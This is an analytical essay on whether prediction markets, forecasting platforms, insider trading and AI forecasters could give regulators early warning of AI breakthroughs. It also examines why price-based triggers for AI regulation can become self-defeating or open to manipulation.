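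The rumor also brought the event forward. Willison wonders whether just knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now lead people to spend millions of dollars on AI to publish one first. If so, a leak that lets forecasters update their forecasts may also leave them less time before the event.

### The jump on P versus NP

After AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, attention turned to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. On November 23, Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) described a panic on social media that AI would solve it next and break the encryption that protects banking.

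Market prices also rose sharply. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who reported that real-money markets put the chance of a resolution before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. McKenzie gave only those two prices for the contract, which was on Kalshi, and they don't show how quickly the price rose or how much money it took to move it. Mowshowitz called the move an overreaction but thought the price should have been above 5% to begin with.

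The old price looks out of date. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050?* was at 45%, up from 33% in December. That 45%, spread evenly over the years to 2050, comes to about 4% before 2028. So the Kalshi price in mid-November was about what Manifold's May forecast implied, before both Navier–Stokes and the October results.

Whether the jump was too large depends on how surprising the Riemann proof should have been. By Bayes' rule,

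P(A | R) = P(A) × P(R | A) / P(R)

where A is a resolution of P versus NP before 2028 and R is the announcement of a Riemann proof in that particular week. About 58 weeks remained until 2028. Suppose, generously, that if P versus NP was going to fall in that time, Riemann was certain to fall too, with every week equally likely. Then P(R | A) is 1/58, or 1.7%.

A trader who believed the Metaculus median of 2035 would have put the chance of a Riemann proof in any one week at about 0.155%. The news should multiply her 5% for P versus NP by about 11, so a price of around 55% makes sense. A trader who used the October figures from the table would have put the weekly chance at about 1%, and the news should raise her estimate only from 5% to about 9%. She would probably have started well above 5%, because the October results also bear on P versus NP. The jump was therefore reasonable only for people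 who had learned little from September and October. A crowd that had kept up would have raised the price earlier and moved it less when the news came.

The prices for other dates were hard to reconcile. With 37 days left in 2026, the contract on a resolution before 2027 was at 16%, which Mowshowitz considered too high. If the price for a resolution before 2028 was 50%, traders were giving a problem still open at New Year a 40% chance of being solved during 2027, or about 5% for every 37 days. That would make a solution about three times as likely in the last 37 days of 2026 as in any similar stretch of 2027. Mowshowitz thought the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

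He did not know the market existed until he saw McKenzie's post, which suggests that few people were watching it when the price was 5%. P versus NP remains open, so we can't yet tell which of the two prices was more accurate.

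## Could company insiders or AI forecasters shorten the delay?

Before the Riemann proof, forecasters lacked Anthropic's private evidence and were slow to use public evidence. Employees who trade on company secrets could move market prices to reflect them, and AI systems could update every forecast as soon as news arrives. So far, though, suspected insiders have mostly traded within hours or days of an announcement. AI forecasters don't leave old forecasts unrevised for months, but one of them gave the Riemann hypothesis an even lower chance than the human crowd did.

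### How a secret gets into a price

Suppose a contract on whether a company will release a model this month trades at 20 cents, and an employee knows the launch is set for next week. She buys "yes", which raises the price. Other traders notice the repeated buying and raise the price at which they will sell, so the market price rises further even though they don't know her reason. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) describes AI bots designed to spot similar trades and alert people to bet in those markets.

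*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) looked for informed trading in 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. It compared contracts about one company or person ("single-name" contracts) with contracts about the economy or financial markets, where hardly anyone holds a decisive secret. Trades moved prices more in the single-name contracts, and the change was almost entirely permanent, which suggests that the trades carried real information. Some of that information may have come from good research rather than leaks. Contracts on AI releases belong to the single-name group.

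One leak in their paper concerned whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. After his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, fraternity brothers bought "no", which proved correct, and the price of "yes" fell from about 70 cents to 30.

The fraternity brothers had to hurry because any of them could have pushed the price first. Someone who alone knows a secret has good reason to buy quietly, since she profits only while the price is wrong. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes an account that first bet on a US strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price still implied a 17% chance. Another account made about $485,000 from $38,500 on contracts about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It paid an average of seven or eight cents for each dollar it collected, and it placed its largest bets only hours before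 the announcement. A regulator watching those prices would have had very little warning.

### Bets on AI releases

The suspected cases of insider trading in AI mostly involve launch dates. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13, 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. Mitts and Ofir mention another trader who seemed to know in advance about OpenAI's web browser.

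Google has had similar trouble. ChainCatcher's *Suspected Google insider leaks the release deadline for Gemini 3.0 Flash* (2025) described several accounts that had all bet on the same 16-day window for that model's release. The accounts may have shared a source inside Google or copied one another. An account called AlphaRaccoon made a larger sum, over $150,000, by correctly predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0, according to Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*.

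In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with running that account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he made about $1.2 million on Polymarket by using confidential company data. But the complaint concerns Google's list of the year's most popular searches, so nobody has shown that the Gemini bets used inside information.

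Even if all these suspicions are correct, a regulator could have learned from the bets only that a product was about to come out. None of the bets concerned what the model could do or whether it was dangerous.

### How far prices move before the news

Insider trading seems common on Polymarket, but it doesn't seem to move prices far in advance. Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 markets for bets that were unusually large, well timed, one-sided and profitable. They flagged 210,718 trader-market pairs, with a win rate of 69.9% and total profits of about $143 million. Selecting partly for profit raises the win rate automatically, but they calculate that chance alone is extremely unlikely to explain it. Profits averaged about $680 per pair, so most of these bets were probably too small to move a busy market much.

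Stephanie's *Polymarket’s “smart money” is just 3% of users, study finds* summarizes a different approach by researchers at London Business School and Yale. They identified 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before one event and became inactive afterward. Per dollar, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much as skilled traders did. But they were active around too few events to explain Polymarket's overall accuracy. The researchers credit that mostly to the 3% of accounts that traded skillfully.

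The most direct measure of early warning comes from Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, who calculates the share of a contract's total price move that happens before the news:

(price just before the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

A contract that opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 cents just before the announcement and ends at a dollar scores 0.5. It would score zero if it stayed at 20 cents until the announcement.

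Nechepurenko started with 12,708 Polymarket contracts on military action, company announcements and regulatory decisions, but could score only 88. The typical score was negative in every group, because prices had drifted away from the eventual outcome before the news. Much of that drift is the harmless decline in price as a deadline approaches and nothing happens, as with the ten-sided die. Correcting for this decline brought the typical score for formal regulatory decisions since 2024 close to zero, but the score for regulatory announcements stayed well below zero.

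Nechepurenko could score only one contract with a publicly documented suspicion of insider trading. It concerned US approval of Bitcoin funds, and about 1% of its price move came before the news. The scores are fragile, since only 12 of the 88 scores held up when Nechepurenko slightly changed the assumed time of the news. Even so, they don't support the idea that leaks regularly move prices long before an announcement.

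Insiders could also damage a market by driving other people away. Standard theory predicts that people who post offers will leave if better-informed traders keep taking those offers. Bartlett and O'Hara found that the people posting offers stayed, and earned 1.91 cents per contract in single-name markets, compared with 0.82 cents in broader ones. Ordinary traders overpay for "yes" on events that mostly don't happen, which more than covers the losses to informed traders. Because this makes "yes" prices too high on average, they will set off a regulator's trigger too often.

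### Why employees can't legally supply the warning

Prediction markets have courted people with inside information, arguing that this makes prices more accurate, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. But at least one of them, Kalshi, has rules against trading on material non-public information and against trading on an outcome the trader can influence, both cited in its August 2026 *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action*. The second rule matters at an AI company, where an engineer who can delay a launch could bet on the delay. Kalshi has also announced that it will verify users' employers before they can trade in certain markets, according to Law360's *Kalshi To Start Requiring Employer Info For Certain Markets*.

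Employers enforce their own rules on prediction-market bets. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI fired an employee for allegedly using confidential company information on prediction markets, and The Information found that more companies are extending their stock-trading policies to cover such bets. Fortune (2026) reported that Beast Industries, YouTube star MrBeast's company, fired a video editor after Kalshi fined him $20,000 and suspended him for two years over trades worth about $4,000.

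US criminal law is less settled. Most of these contracts probably aren't securities, so the usual insider trading rules for stocks don't apply. Mitts and Ofir point out that prosecutors who charge wire fraud instead have to show that the information was commercially valuable to whoever it was taken from. That is difficult with news of a celebrity's engagement but much easier with a company's information. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) reports that the complaint against Spagnuolo describes the search data as valuable because an early leak could cost Google advertising revenue and spoil a coordinated launch. The same argument would apply at least as well to an AI model's release date.

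These rules don't stop all inside trading. In the Columbia Law School interview *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts says most of it is very difficult or impossible to detect. He considers the soldier charged over the Maduro bets an exception, because the man used a personal email address and was easy to trace. So an AI contract's price reflects some unknown amount of inside knowledge. If the price stays flat, a regulator can't tell whether employees have nothing to report or are obeying the law.

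### What would stay secret anyway

Even if a government let employees of AI companies trade freely, they couldn't reveal a breakthrough before it happened. The companies kept the finished Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs private for less than a week, so trades based on the finished proofs could have given less than a week's warning. An employee who followed the Riemann work closely might have begun buying a few weeks before the announcement, but would have had to guess whether the work would succeed.

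Companies can keep other information private for longer. They can measure an unreleased model's abilities for as long as they hold it back, and they usually know a planned launch date well before the public does. But a trade can reveal this information only if someone has created a contract on it. For example, an employee who learns that a model has failed an internal safety test can't easily reveal that by betting on which company will have the best model in June.

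Competitors would also learn from a jump in the price and could start a rival effort, as OpenAI did in response to the rumor about the Millennium problems.

An internal market of the kind Abaluck suggests avoids some of these problems, because employees trade only with one another and the information stays inside the company. The best evidence comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), which studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. These markets had little trading and small rewards, but they still beat the companies' own expert forecasts. Their mean squared error was up to 25% lower, which, after taking the square root, means a typical error up to about 13% smaller.

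Traders in Google's internal market were too optimistic about the company, although the bias shrank as they gained experience. At an AI company, the same bias might make a serious accident look less likely than it is. Internal markets mostly cover ordinary business questions such as sales and deadlines, so it isn't clear they would forecast rare disasters as well. Their prices would help a regulator only if the company had to hand them over.

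### How accurate are AI forecasters?

AI forecasters are cheap enough to run every day, which would remove the stale entries that slow a platform's response to news. After Metaculus's tournament for forecasting bots in the fall of 2025, the builders of the 15 best bots reported spending about $1.40 per question. At that price, revising 1,000 forecasts every day would cost about $510,000 a year. The crowd forecast on a Metaculus question with little activity can take months to reflect big news, so daily revision would be a large improvement if the bots are accurate.

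In Metaculus's direct comparisons, they weren't as good as the best people. Metaculus had a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answer the same questions in four successive quarters. A score below zero means that the bots did worse:

| Quarter | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
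| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The gap didn't shrink over the year, but the figures don't show that it grew, because the questions and bots changed each quarter and the intervals overlap. As of May 2026, the professionals were still ahead of every individual bot on Metaculus's leaderboard, although the bots were improving.

AI does well against ordinary forecasters. In the site's spring 2026 cup, a bot built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 participants. This rank is less impressive than it sounds, because many people answered only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the bot's 33rd place was slightly below the middle.

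ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, shows similar results. In October 2025, the best AI model had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Metaculus's own trend line had them catching up in June 2027. The models that settled Navier–Stokes and Riemann came after these comparisons, so the best AI forecasters are probably better now than these scores suggest, and may have caught up.

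Claims that AI had caught up before then mostly relied on backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events whose outcomes are already known. A web search may turn up an article written after the event, or the outcome may be in the model's training data, and telling the model to ignore that data doesn't work well. One of the more careful systems also forecast 64 live markets, but its developers said these were too few to distinguish the system statistically from the market.

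Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from early 2026, argues that even if an AI system beat the superforecasters on that test, the win would prove less than the headlines imply. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024, while the AI systems keep answering new ones, so the comparison depends on how the scores are adjusted for question difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sports or financial data, which suit AI systems. New systems also enter every two weeks, so one may eventually win by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky win, the chance of at least one such win would be 64%.

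Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in whether they beat AI. But its figures show superforecasters well ahead on questions taken from prediction markets, where the nearest AI's error score was almost 50% higher than theirs. Its most relevant point here is that ForecastBench doesn't test how forecasters update. An AI could be as accurate as superforecasters in its first answer to every question and still update faster or slower than they do when news arrives.

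### Does constant revision help with a jump?

Revising more often helps only if the forecaster weighs the news properly each time. Claude failed to do so when asked how likely a certain level of effort was to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days. It answered 0.05% and described any figure above 0.5% as "badly miscalibrated", according to screenshots reported by Mowshowitz.

If the chance of a proof were Claude's 0.05% in every 40-day window, the median wait would be about 150 years. The human crowd's median of 2035, spread evenly over the years, implies about 0.9% for 40 days, or 18 times Claude's figure. Even the rate at which Millennium problems were solved before AI, 1.3% per problem per year, implies 0.14%. The comparison is rough because Claude was judging one particular effort, while the other figures count a proof by anyone. Claude's figure still seems hard to justify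 by the fall of 2026, and asking Claude again every hour would presumably have produced a similar number each time.

Looking back, Claude identified as its biggest error that it hadn't treated the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask about a specific effort and a 40-day window unless they have a reason, and one possible reason is that the proof already exists. Suppose such a question is 200 times as likely if the effort has succeeded as if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds become

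(0.05 / 99.95) × 200 = 0.1

which is a probability of about 9%. The factor of 200 is a guess, but even a factor of 20 would lift the forecast to 1%. Mowshowitz adds that Claude made several other mistakes and that nothing had earned it such confidence.

Correcting this error wouldn't help a regulator's system much. If software asks the same 1,000 questions every morning, its question about the Riemann hypothesis is no evidence of whether anyone has a proof. The choice of question is a clue only when someone with some knowledge made it, which makes it another kind of inside information.

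Constant revision can also create false alarms, because an AI model may give a slightly different answer each time it is asked. Suppose the right probability is 7%, the answers vary randomly around it with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the trigger is 10%. A single answer has about a 7% chance of crossing the trigger by accident. With a fresh answer every hour, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 81%. Averaging five answers each hour cuts that chance to about 1%, so the problem is easy to fix if the errors really are random.

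### Whether AI inherits the crowd's anchor

Errors that the bots share don't average out. If the errors of any two bots have a correlation of 0.8, averaging 1,000 bots removes only about a fifth of the error variance, so the average is only slightly more accurate than a single bot. A correlation that high is plausible, because many bots run on the same few models, which learned from much of the same text.

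For the Riemann hypothesis, that text includes more than a century of mathematicians describing how hard the problem is, and very little about what AI could do in October 2026. The human forecasters knew the same history, but an AI may rely on it more because its training data ends at a fixed date. On Daily Oracle, a benchmark built from daily news, models got worse as their training data aged, and their accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by about a fifth over four years. Letting the models search for recent articles reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it.

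Bots can also anchor directly on the crowd's forecasts. Metaculus tuned one bot's instructions to keep its answers close to the community prediction. On about 350 live questions, the tuned bot averaged 2.76 points per question, while the same bot with its original instructions averaged 4.71. Metaculus hasn't established why, but the tuned bot may have learned to copy outdated forecasts.

Giving an AI forecaster inside access, as Abaluck proposes for his evaluators, would supply evidence that the crowd lacks, but the forecaster would still have to give that evidence enough weight. Unlike a human panel, an AI forecaster can be tested for this fairly easily before the next breakthrough. A regulator can run one copy with all the news up to October 5, 2026, and another with the news up to October 7, and compare their forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis. Both copies must come from a model trained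 before those dates, or their training data may include what happened. If the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis raises the 40-day forecast only from 0.05% to 0.06%, the system is underreacting.

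## What happens to a forecast once a policy depends on it?

Forecasts of the Riemann proof had no effect on when it arrived, but a forecast that triggers regulation can change the outcome it predicts. If regulators block a dangerous product because a disaster looks likely, the disaster becomes less likely, and forecasters who expect this should lower their estimates in advance. Under some rules, no estimate they could give would be correct.

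### A trigger with no correct price

Suppose a new AI system has a 60% chance of causing a disaster if regulators do nothing, and a 5% chance if they stop its release. A market contract pays a dollar if the disaster happens, and regulators have promised to stop the release if the price reaches 50 cents. At any price of 50 cents or more, regulators would act, so the contract would be worth only 5 cents and traders would sell. At any lower price, regulators would do nothing, so the contract would be worth 60 cents and traders would buy, which means that no price matches the contract's value.

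If a is the chance that regulators act, the contract is worth

60 − 55a cents

Under the promised rule, regulators always act if the price is 50 cents or more and never act if it is lower. The contract is therefore worth less than 50 cents whenever its price is at or above 50 cents, and more than 50 cents whenever its price is below that. The price could settle at exactly 50 cents if regulators acted only about 18% of the time at that price, but then they would do nothing about a 60% risk in the other 82% of cases. Moving the question to a forecasting platform doesn't help, because the platform also scores people on whether the disaster happens.

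Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed that central banks face this problem if they steer strictly by private inflation forecasts. Forecasters who trust the bank to hit its target will predict the target, whatever is happening in the economy, so the bank can't learn from their forecasts what it needs to do. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that central banks ultimately have to rely on their own model of the economy.

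*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) extended the argument to bank supervisors, company boards and others who step in when a price looks bad. They call this use of market data "self-defeating". A middling share price, for example, may mean that the chief executive is mediocre and will stay, or that he is terrible and the board is about to replace him.

A weaker response to an AI risk creates the same ambiguity. Suppose regulators can only halve the risk, and want to do so when it would otherwise be at least 50%. A price of 30 cents could then mean a 30% risk that they should leave alone or a 60% risk that traders expect them to halve. In this example, regulators can tell such cases apart if their own estimate is within about 12 points of the truth. Bond and colleagues therefore regard market prices and a regulator's own information as complements, which supports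 Abaluck's demand for access to the labs.

They also suggest a second market, on whether regulators will act. If the disaster contract is at 5 cents and the second contract is near zero, traders think the system is safe without intervention. If the second contract is instead near a dollar, traders think the system is safe only because regulators will step in. In the model, adding this market solves the problem completely, however little the regulators know.

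A trigger can also make the person who discovers the danger lose money. Suppose the disaster contract trades at 20 cents, and a researcher works out that the risk without action is 60%. She buys at 20 cents, the price reaches 50, and regulators stop the release. Her contracts are now worth 5 cents, so she has lost 15 cents on each, even though her warning was correct. She could sell just before regulators act, but only to somebody who doesn't foresee that the price will fall. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) models a similar effect, in which speculators have less reason to trade on what they know because the government will act on the price.

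### Bonds that convert when a share price falls

Economists have examined price triggers closely in banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, many proposed that banks issue bonds that turn into shares when the bank gets into trouble, which would cut the bank's debts when raising new money is hardest. Several wanted the bonds to convert automatically when the bank's share price fell below a set level.

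They preferred share prices because accounts lag behind events. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018), losses at US commercial banks that failed in the crisis averaged around 25% of their assets, although on average their accounts still showed positive capital when they closed.

Sundaresan and Wang (2015) argued in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* that such a bond leaves the bank's shares with either no correct price or more than one, unless conversion transfers no value between shareholders and bondholders. Suppose the trigger is $5. If a share is worth $3.50 without conversion and conversion would add $2, no price is correct, for the same reason as with the disaster contract. If a share is worth $5.50 without conversion and conversion would take away $2, both $5.50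 and $3.50 are correct. Traders pay $5.50 if they expect no conversion, and $3.50 if they expect one, which triggers it.

Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) found an error in one of Sundaresan and Wang's theorems and showed that a single correct price can exist when conversion hurts shareholders, as it does with some bank bonds. This result doesn't extend to a disaster trigger, which resembles the case where conversion helps shareholders. In both, the response pushes the price back across the threshold that triggered it.

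All the real bonds issued by 2018 used accounting triggers, so they provide no evidence about price triggers. *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2013) tested price triggers in a laboratory with 424 students. Groups of ten traded an asset worth between $2 and $8, and a median price below $5 triggered conversion.

When conversion added $2 and the asset was worth slightly less than $5, the trigger produced the wrong decision 58% of the time. Prices missed the asset's final value by about $1.60 on average, compared with 21 cents when conversion was impossible. When conversion took away $2 and the asset was worth slightly more than $5, the decision was wrong 67% of the time. Decisions were mostly right when the asset's value was further from $5.

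Errors in close cases matter least, since it makes little difference whether regulators act on a risk of 49% or 51%. But in theory, the range over which forecasts are unreliable is as wide as the effect of the response. Conversion moved the asset's value by $2 within a range of $6, whereas stopping the AI release in the example moves the risk by 55 points out of 100.

In other sessions, Davis and colleagues had students play regulators, who saw the price and decided whether to convert. The students made errors over a wider range of values than the automatic trigger did. Adding the second market that Bond and colleagues recommend made prices more accurate but hardly reduced the overall number of wrong decisions.

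A follow-up by Davis and Prescott (2017) found that the automatic trigger made fewer errors than regulators when conversion raised the asset's value, and that regulators did better when conversion lowered it. The disaster trigger resembles the first case, so this is mild evidence for automatic rules over officials who interpret a price using their own judgment. In one version, regulators had a 50% chance of learning the asset's true value. Traders tended to assume that regulators always knew it, which caused frequent errors when regulators didn't.

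### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

A trigger can avoid the circularity by using measured events instead of prices. In 2017 the World Bank issued $320 million of bonds that would send part of the buyers' money to poor countries if an outbreak met certain conditions. The conditions concerned reported cases and their growth, which don't change because somebody expects a payment.

The COVID-19 outbreak began in China at the end of December 2019. Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds* reports that the outbreak had met all the conditions by March 31, 2020, three months later. The last one was exponential growth of cases in poor countries, according to Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds*. By then, countries had reported about 750,000 cases worldwide.

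An outside firm confirmed the result in mid-April. On April 27, the World Bank announced that 64 countries would share $195.84 million (*PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries*, 2020). The bonds supplied $132.5 million of this, in a payout scheduled for May 15 (ProgramBusiness, *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million*, 2020). The last of the money reached the countries by September 30 (World Bank, 2020), nine months after the outbreak began.

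A forecast could have shortened only the first three months of that delay, because the other six were spent confirming the result, dividing the money and transferring it. But a forecast trigger might have worked well here, because the circularity is severe only when the response is powerful enough to prevent the event. A payment of $196 million could buy medical equipment but was far too small to stop a pandemic, so expecting it would have given forecasters almost no reason to lower their estimates of global cases.

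### Betting on what happens without action

Regulators who want to keep a powerful response can instead ask whether the disaster will happen if they don't act. Abaluck's evaluators answer questions of this kind. In a market, the contract pays a dollar if regulators do nothing and the disaster happens, and traders get their money back if regulators act. The contract in the first example can then trade at 60 cents even though everyone expects regulators to stop the release.

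But the refund removes the profit from the trades that regulators need. Suppose the price is 40%, a trader knows the true probability is 60%, and the market uses Hanson's formula with b set to $100. If the bets stood, she could expect to earn about $8 by moving the price to 60%. But regulators act at 50%, so she would get a refund and earn nothing. If she stops at 49%, regulators don't act and she can expect to earn nearly $6. A trader who cares only about money will therefore leave the price just below the level at which regulators would act.

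Somebody else might push the price over 50%, since the refund means that doing so only ties up their money. But a person who wants the release stopped for other reasons can do the same. Traders who know that the risk is low can profit by selling until the price is back below 50%, so that person succeeds only if they can outspend those traders.

One response is to make the decision at random in a small share of cases. In this example, regulators would draw lots whenever the price was above the trigger, and do nothing one time in 20. The bets would count in those cases. If the market multiplied gains and losses by 20, the trader could again expect to make about $8 by moving the price to 60%, but she would need enough money to cover losses 20 times as large.

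The drawback of this repair is that it sometimes exposes the public to the full danger. In the example, the overall chance of disaster rises from 5% to 7.75%, which a government would probably not accept for an event that could kill a million people. Random exceptions are much easier to defend for small decisions, such as whether to delay a release by two weeks for more tests, and they would also show whether the conditional forecasts were accurate.

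Even a correct conditional price can mislead regulators about what their actions achieve. Suppose half of all new systems are dangerous, with a 60% risk of disaster if regulators do nothing and 5% if they pause the system. The other half have a 1% risk either way. Regulators have inside information, and 95% of the time they correctly pause the dangerous systems and leave the safe ones alone. Traders can't tell the systems apart. The correct prices are then:

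| | Correct conditional price | Risk if regulators treated every system this way |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators do nothing | 4.0% | 30.5% |
| Regulators pause the system | 4.8% | 3.0% |

Always pausing would cut the risk of disaster by about nine-tenths, but a politician who compared the two prices would conclude that pauses make disasters slightly more likely. The comparison is misleading because regulators mostly pause dangerous systems, so a decision not to pause is a sign that the system is safe.

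Making every decision by lottery would fix this, because inaction would then reveal nothing about the system. Regulators could also publish what they know and let the market respond before they decide. Bond and colleagues favor such disclosure in their setting, but they warn that a bank may give less access to a supervisor who publishes the findings. AI companies, which have trade secrets to protect, would probably react the same way.

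Abaluck's evaluators don't bet, so refunds can't discourage them. But if a forecast of 60% leads to a pause, nobody will learn whether 60% was right. Regulators could check the evaluators' disaster forecasts only when those forecasts were too low to trigger a pause.

### Manipulating the price to change the policy

If a market price can stop a product release, some people have a reason to move it even if they lose money on the bet. The developer wants the price low, and a competitor may want it high. Suppose the conditional contract correctly stands at 60%, with the liquidity parameter b at $10,000. Pushing it down to 45% takes about $2,900, and the expected loss is only about $450. Other traders may push it back, but a company that would lose millions from a delay could afford to do this repeatedly.

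People have tried to manipulate prediction markets when less was at stake. Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* describes how Germany's Free Democrats emailed party members before the 1999 Berlin election, asking them to buy the party's contracts because a newspaper was printing the prices every day. In October 2012, one large order on Intrade raised the price of a Mitt Romney contract from about 41 to 49 cents, but the price soon fell back. A trader who repeatedly pushed prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets in 2000 lost money as other traders reversed each move.

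Busy markets are therefore fairly hard to manipulate for long. On one December afternoon, moving Kalshi's price for JD Vance winning the 2028 presidential election from 30 to 33 cents would have taken a little over $30,000, and Free Systems predicts that traders would have reversed the move at once. Its author receives consulting income from an investor in Kalshi, but the historical cases also suggest that busy markets recover quickly. This is less reassuring for AI contracts, which trade in quieter markets, because Rasooly and Rozzi's random bets distorted quiet markets for weeks.

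Sealed AI evaluators remove the need to fool other traders, but a company can still withhold evidence from the evaluators. Abaluck acknowledges that labs might do this to avoid a shutdown. He wants audits to check that the evaluators have received everything, and penalties ranging from large fines to criminal liability and loss of permission to train or release advanced models.

The possibility of manipulation can do damage even when nobody attempts it. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which eight traders bought and sold three contracts, one for each possible state of the world. Each trader knew of one state that was false, and together they knew enough to identify the true one. Four managers, who knew only the trading prices, then voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 points if the chosen policy matched the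 true state, lost 400 if it didn't, and earned 100 if the group kept the status quo.

In some rounds, two traders would earn 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half the sessions, everyone knew whether these manipulators were present. In the other half, the managers knew only that there was a 50% chance they were.

Suspicion of manipulation led managers to make worse decisions even in rounds with no manipulators. In those rounds, the highest price identified the true state 93% of the time when managers knew the market was clean and 95% of the time when they didn't. But when they didn't know, the share of managers who followed prices fell from 89% to 76%, and votes for the status quo rose from 2% to 13%. The suspicious managers' votes were worth 237 points on average, 37% less than the 374 they would have earned by following the highest price.

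When manipulators were present, the highest price was still right about 70% of the time. Managers could have beaten the status quo on average by following it, but they often ignored it or voted against it, and ended up with less than 100 points. They distrusted even clear signals, although the highest price was right in 25 of the 28 markets where it was at least four times the next one.

The managers were students, and a real regulator would have other evidence to check a price against. She would also hear from lawyers and lobbyists that the price was rigged. Any company facing a pause has a reason to claim this, whether or not it is true, so a trigger needs safeguards that outsiders can see.

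### Softer triggers and what they cost in time

Bank supervisors have generally been reluctant to commit to acting automatically on a market price. *Self-Destroying Prophecies?* (Birchler and Facchinetti, 2007) quotes one Swiss supervisor as saying, "I do not need a spring gun." Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, suggested in 2001 that large moves in the price of a bank's debt could prompt closer monitoring instead.

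An inquiry may not lead to action, so traders don't have to assume that regulators will remove the danger. But this helps only if the trigger is low enough. Suppose an inquiry into the 60% risk has a 90% chance of ending in action. The ordinary disaster contract is then worth 60 − 55 × 0.9, or 10.5 cents. It has a consistent price with a 10-cent trigger, but still not with a 50-cent one. The lower trigger causes many more false alarms, but a false alarm that sends inspectors does much less harm than one that halts development.

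The inquiry uses up some of the warning time. If the price crosses the trigger eight weeks before a disaster and the inquiry takes six, regulators have two weeks left to act. They may also be tempted to prolong the inquiry, so it needs a deadline. When Davis and Prescott let their student regulators pay to wait for better information, the students waited too often, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland.

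Regulators could also respond in proportion to the price. In an example from Birchler and Facchinetti, a supervisor always halves a bank's risk of failure. If the market puts the risk at 3%, the supervisor can infer that it would be 6% without help, and halving it produces the 3% the market expected. This works because riskier banks remain riskier after the supervisor acts. If the supervisor brought every bank down to the same risk, all banks would have the same price, and the supervisor couldn't use it to infer their original risks.

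For AI, a modest price might lead to extra inspections, a higher price to stronger security, and an even higher price to limits on who may use the model. Mild measures would start before a single trigger would have gone off, but the strongest measures would come last. The scheme also requires regulators and traders to know roughly how much each measure reduces the risk. In *Contingent Capital*, Prescott (2011) gives a sliding rule that works for his example of a bank bond, but he had to fit it carefully to that bank's numbers, and nobody has comparable numbers for AI safeguards.

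A trigger that requires a sustained crossing protects against brief manipulation. Free Systems recommends that the prices prediction markets supply for television be averages weighted by time or volume, instead of the latest trade. A regulator could also base a trigger on a time-weighted average. Suppose the trigger is a seven-day average of 50%. If somebody pushes the price from 10% to 90% for 12 hours, the average rises by less than 6 points. If real news lifts the price from 10% to 80%, the average takes four days to reach 50%, or just over six days if the news lifts the price only to 55%.

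A delay of a few days would rarely matter for a risk spread over a year, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than four days after obtaining it. In a thin market, a forecast that stays past the threshold is also weak evidence, because an error can easily last a week.

Requiring several sources to agree makes manipulation harder, since a company would have to distort a market, a platform and a panel together. But the slowest source then sets the pace. Suppose clear news reaches a busy market within a day, and the platform question has 300 forecasters. Using the earlier estimates for platforms and quarterly panels, the delays would be:

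| Sources that must cross the trigger | Time until action |
|---|---|
| Market alone | 1 day |
| Market and a platform with 25 entries a week | 6 days |
| Market and a platform with 2 entries a week | 11.5 weeks |
| Market, platform and quarterly panel | Up to 17 weeks |

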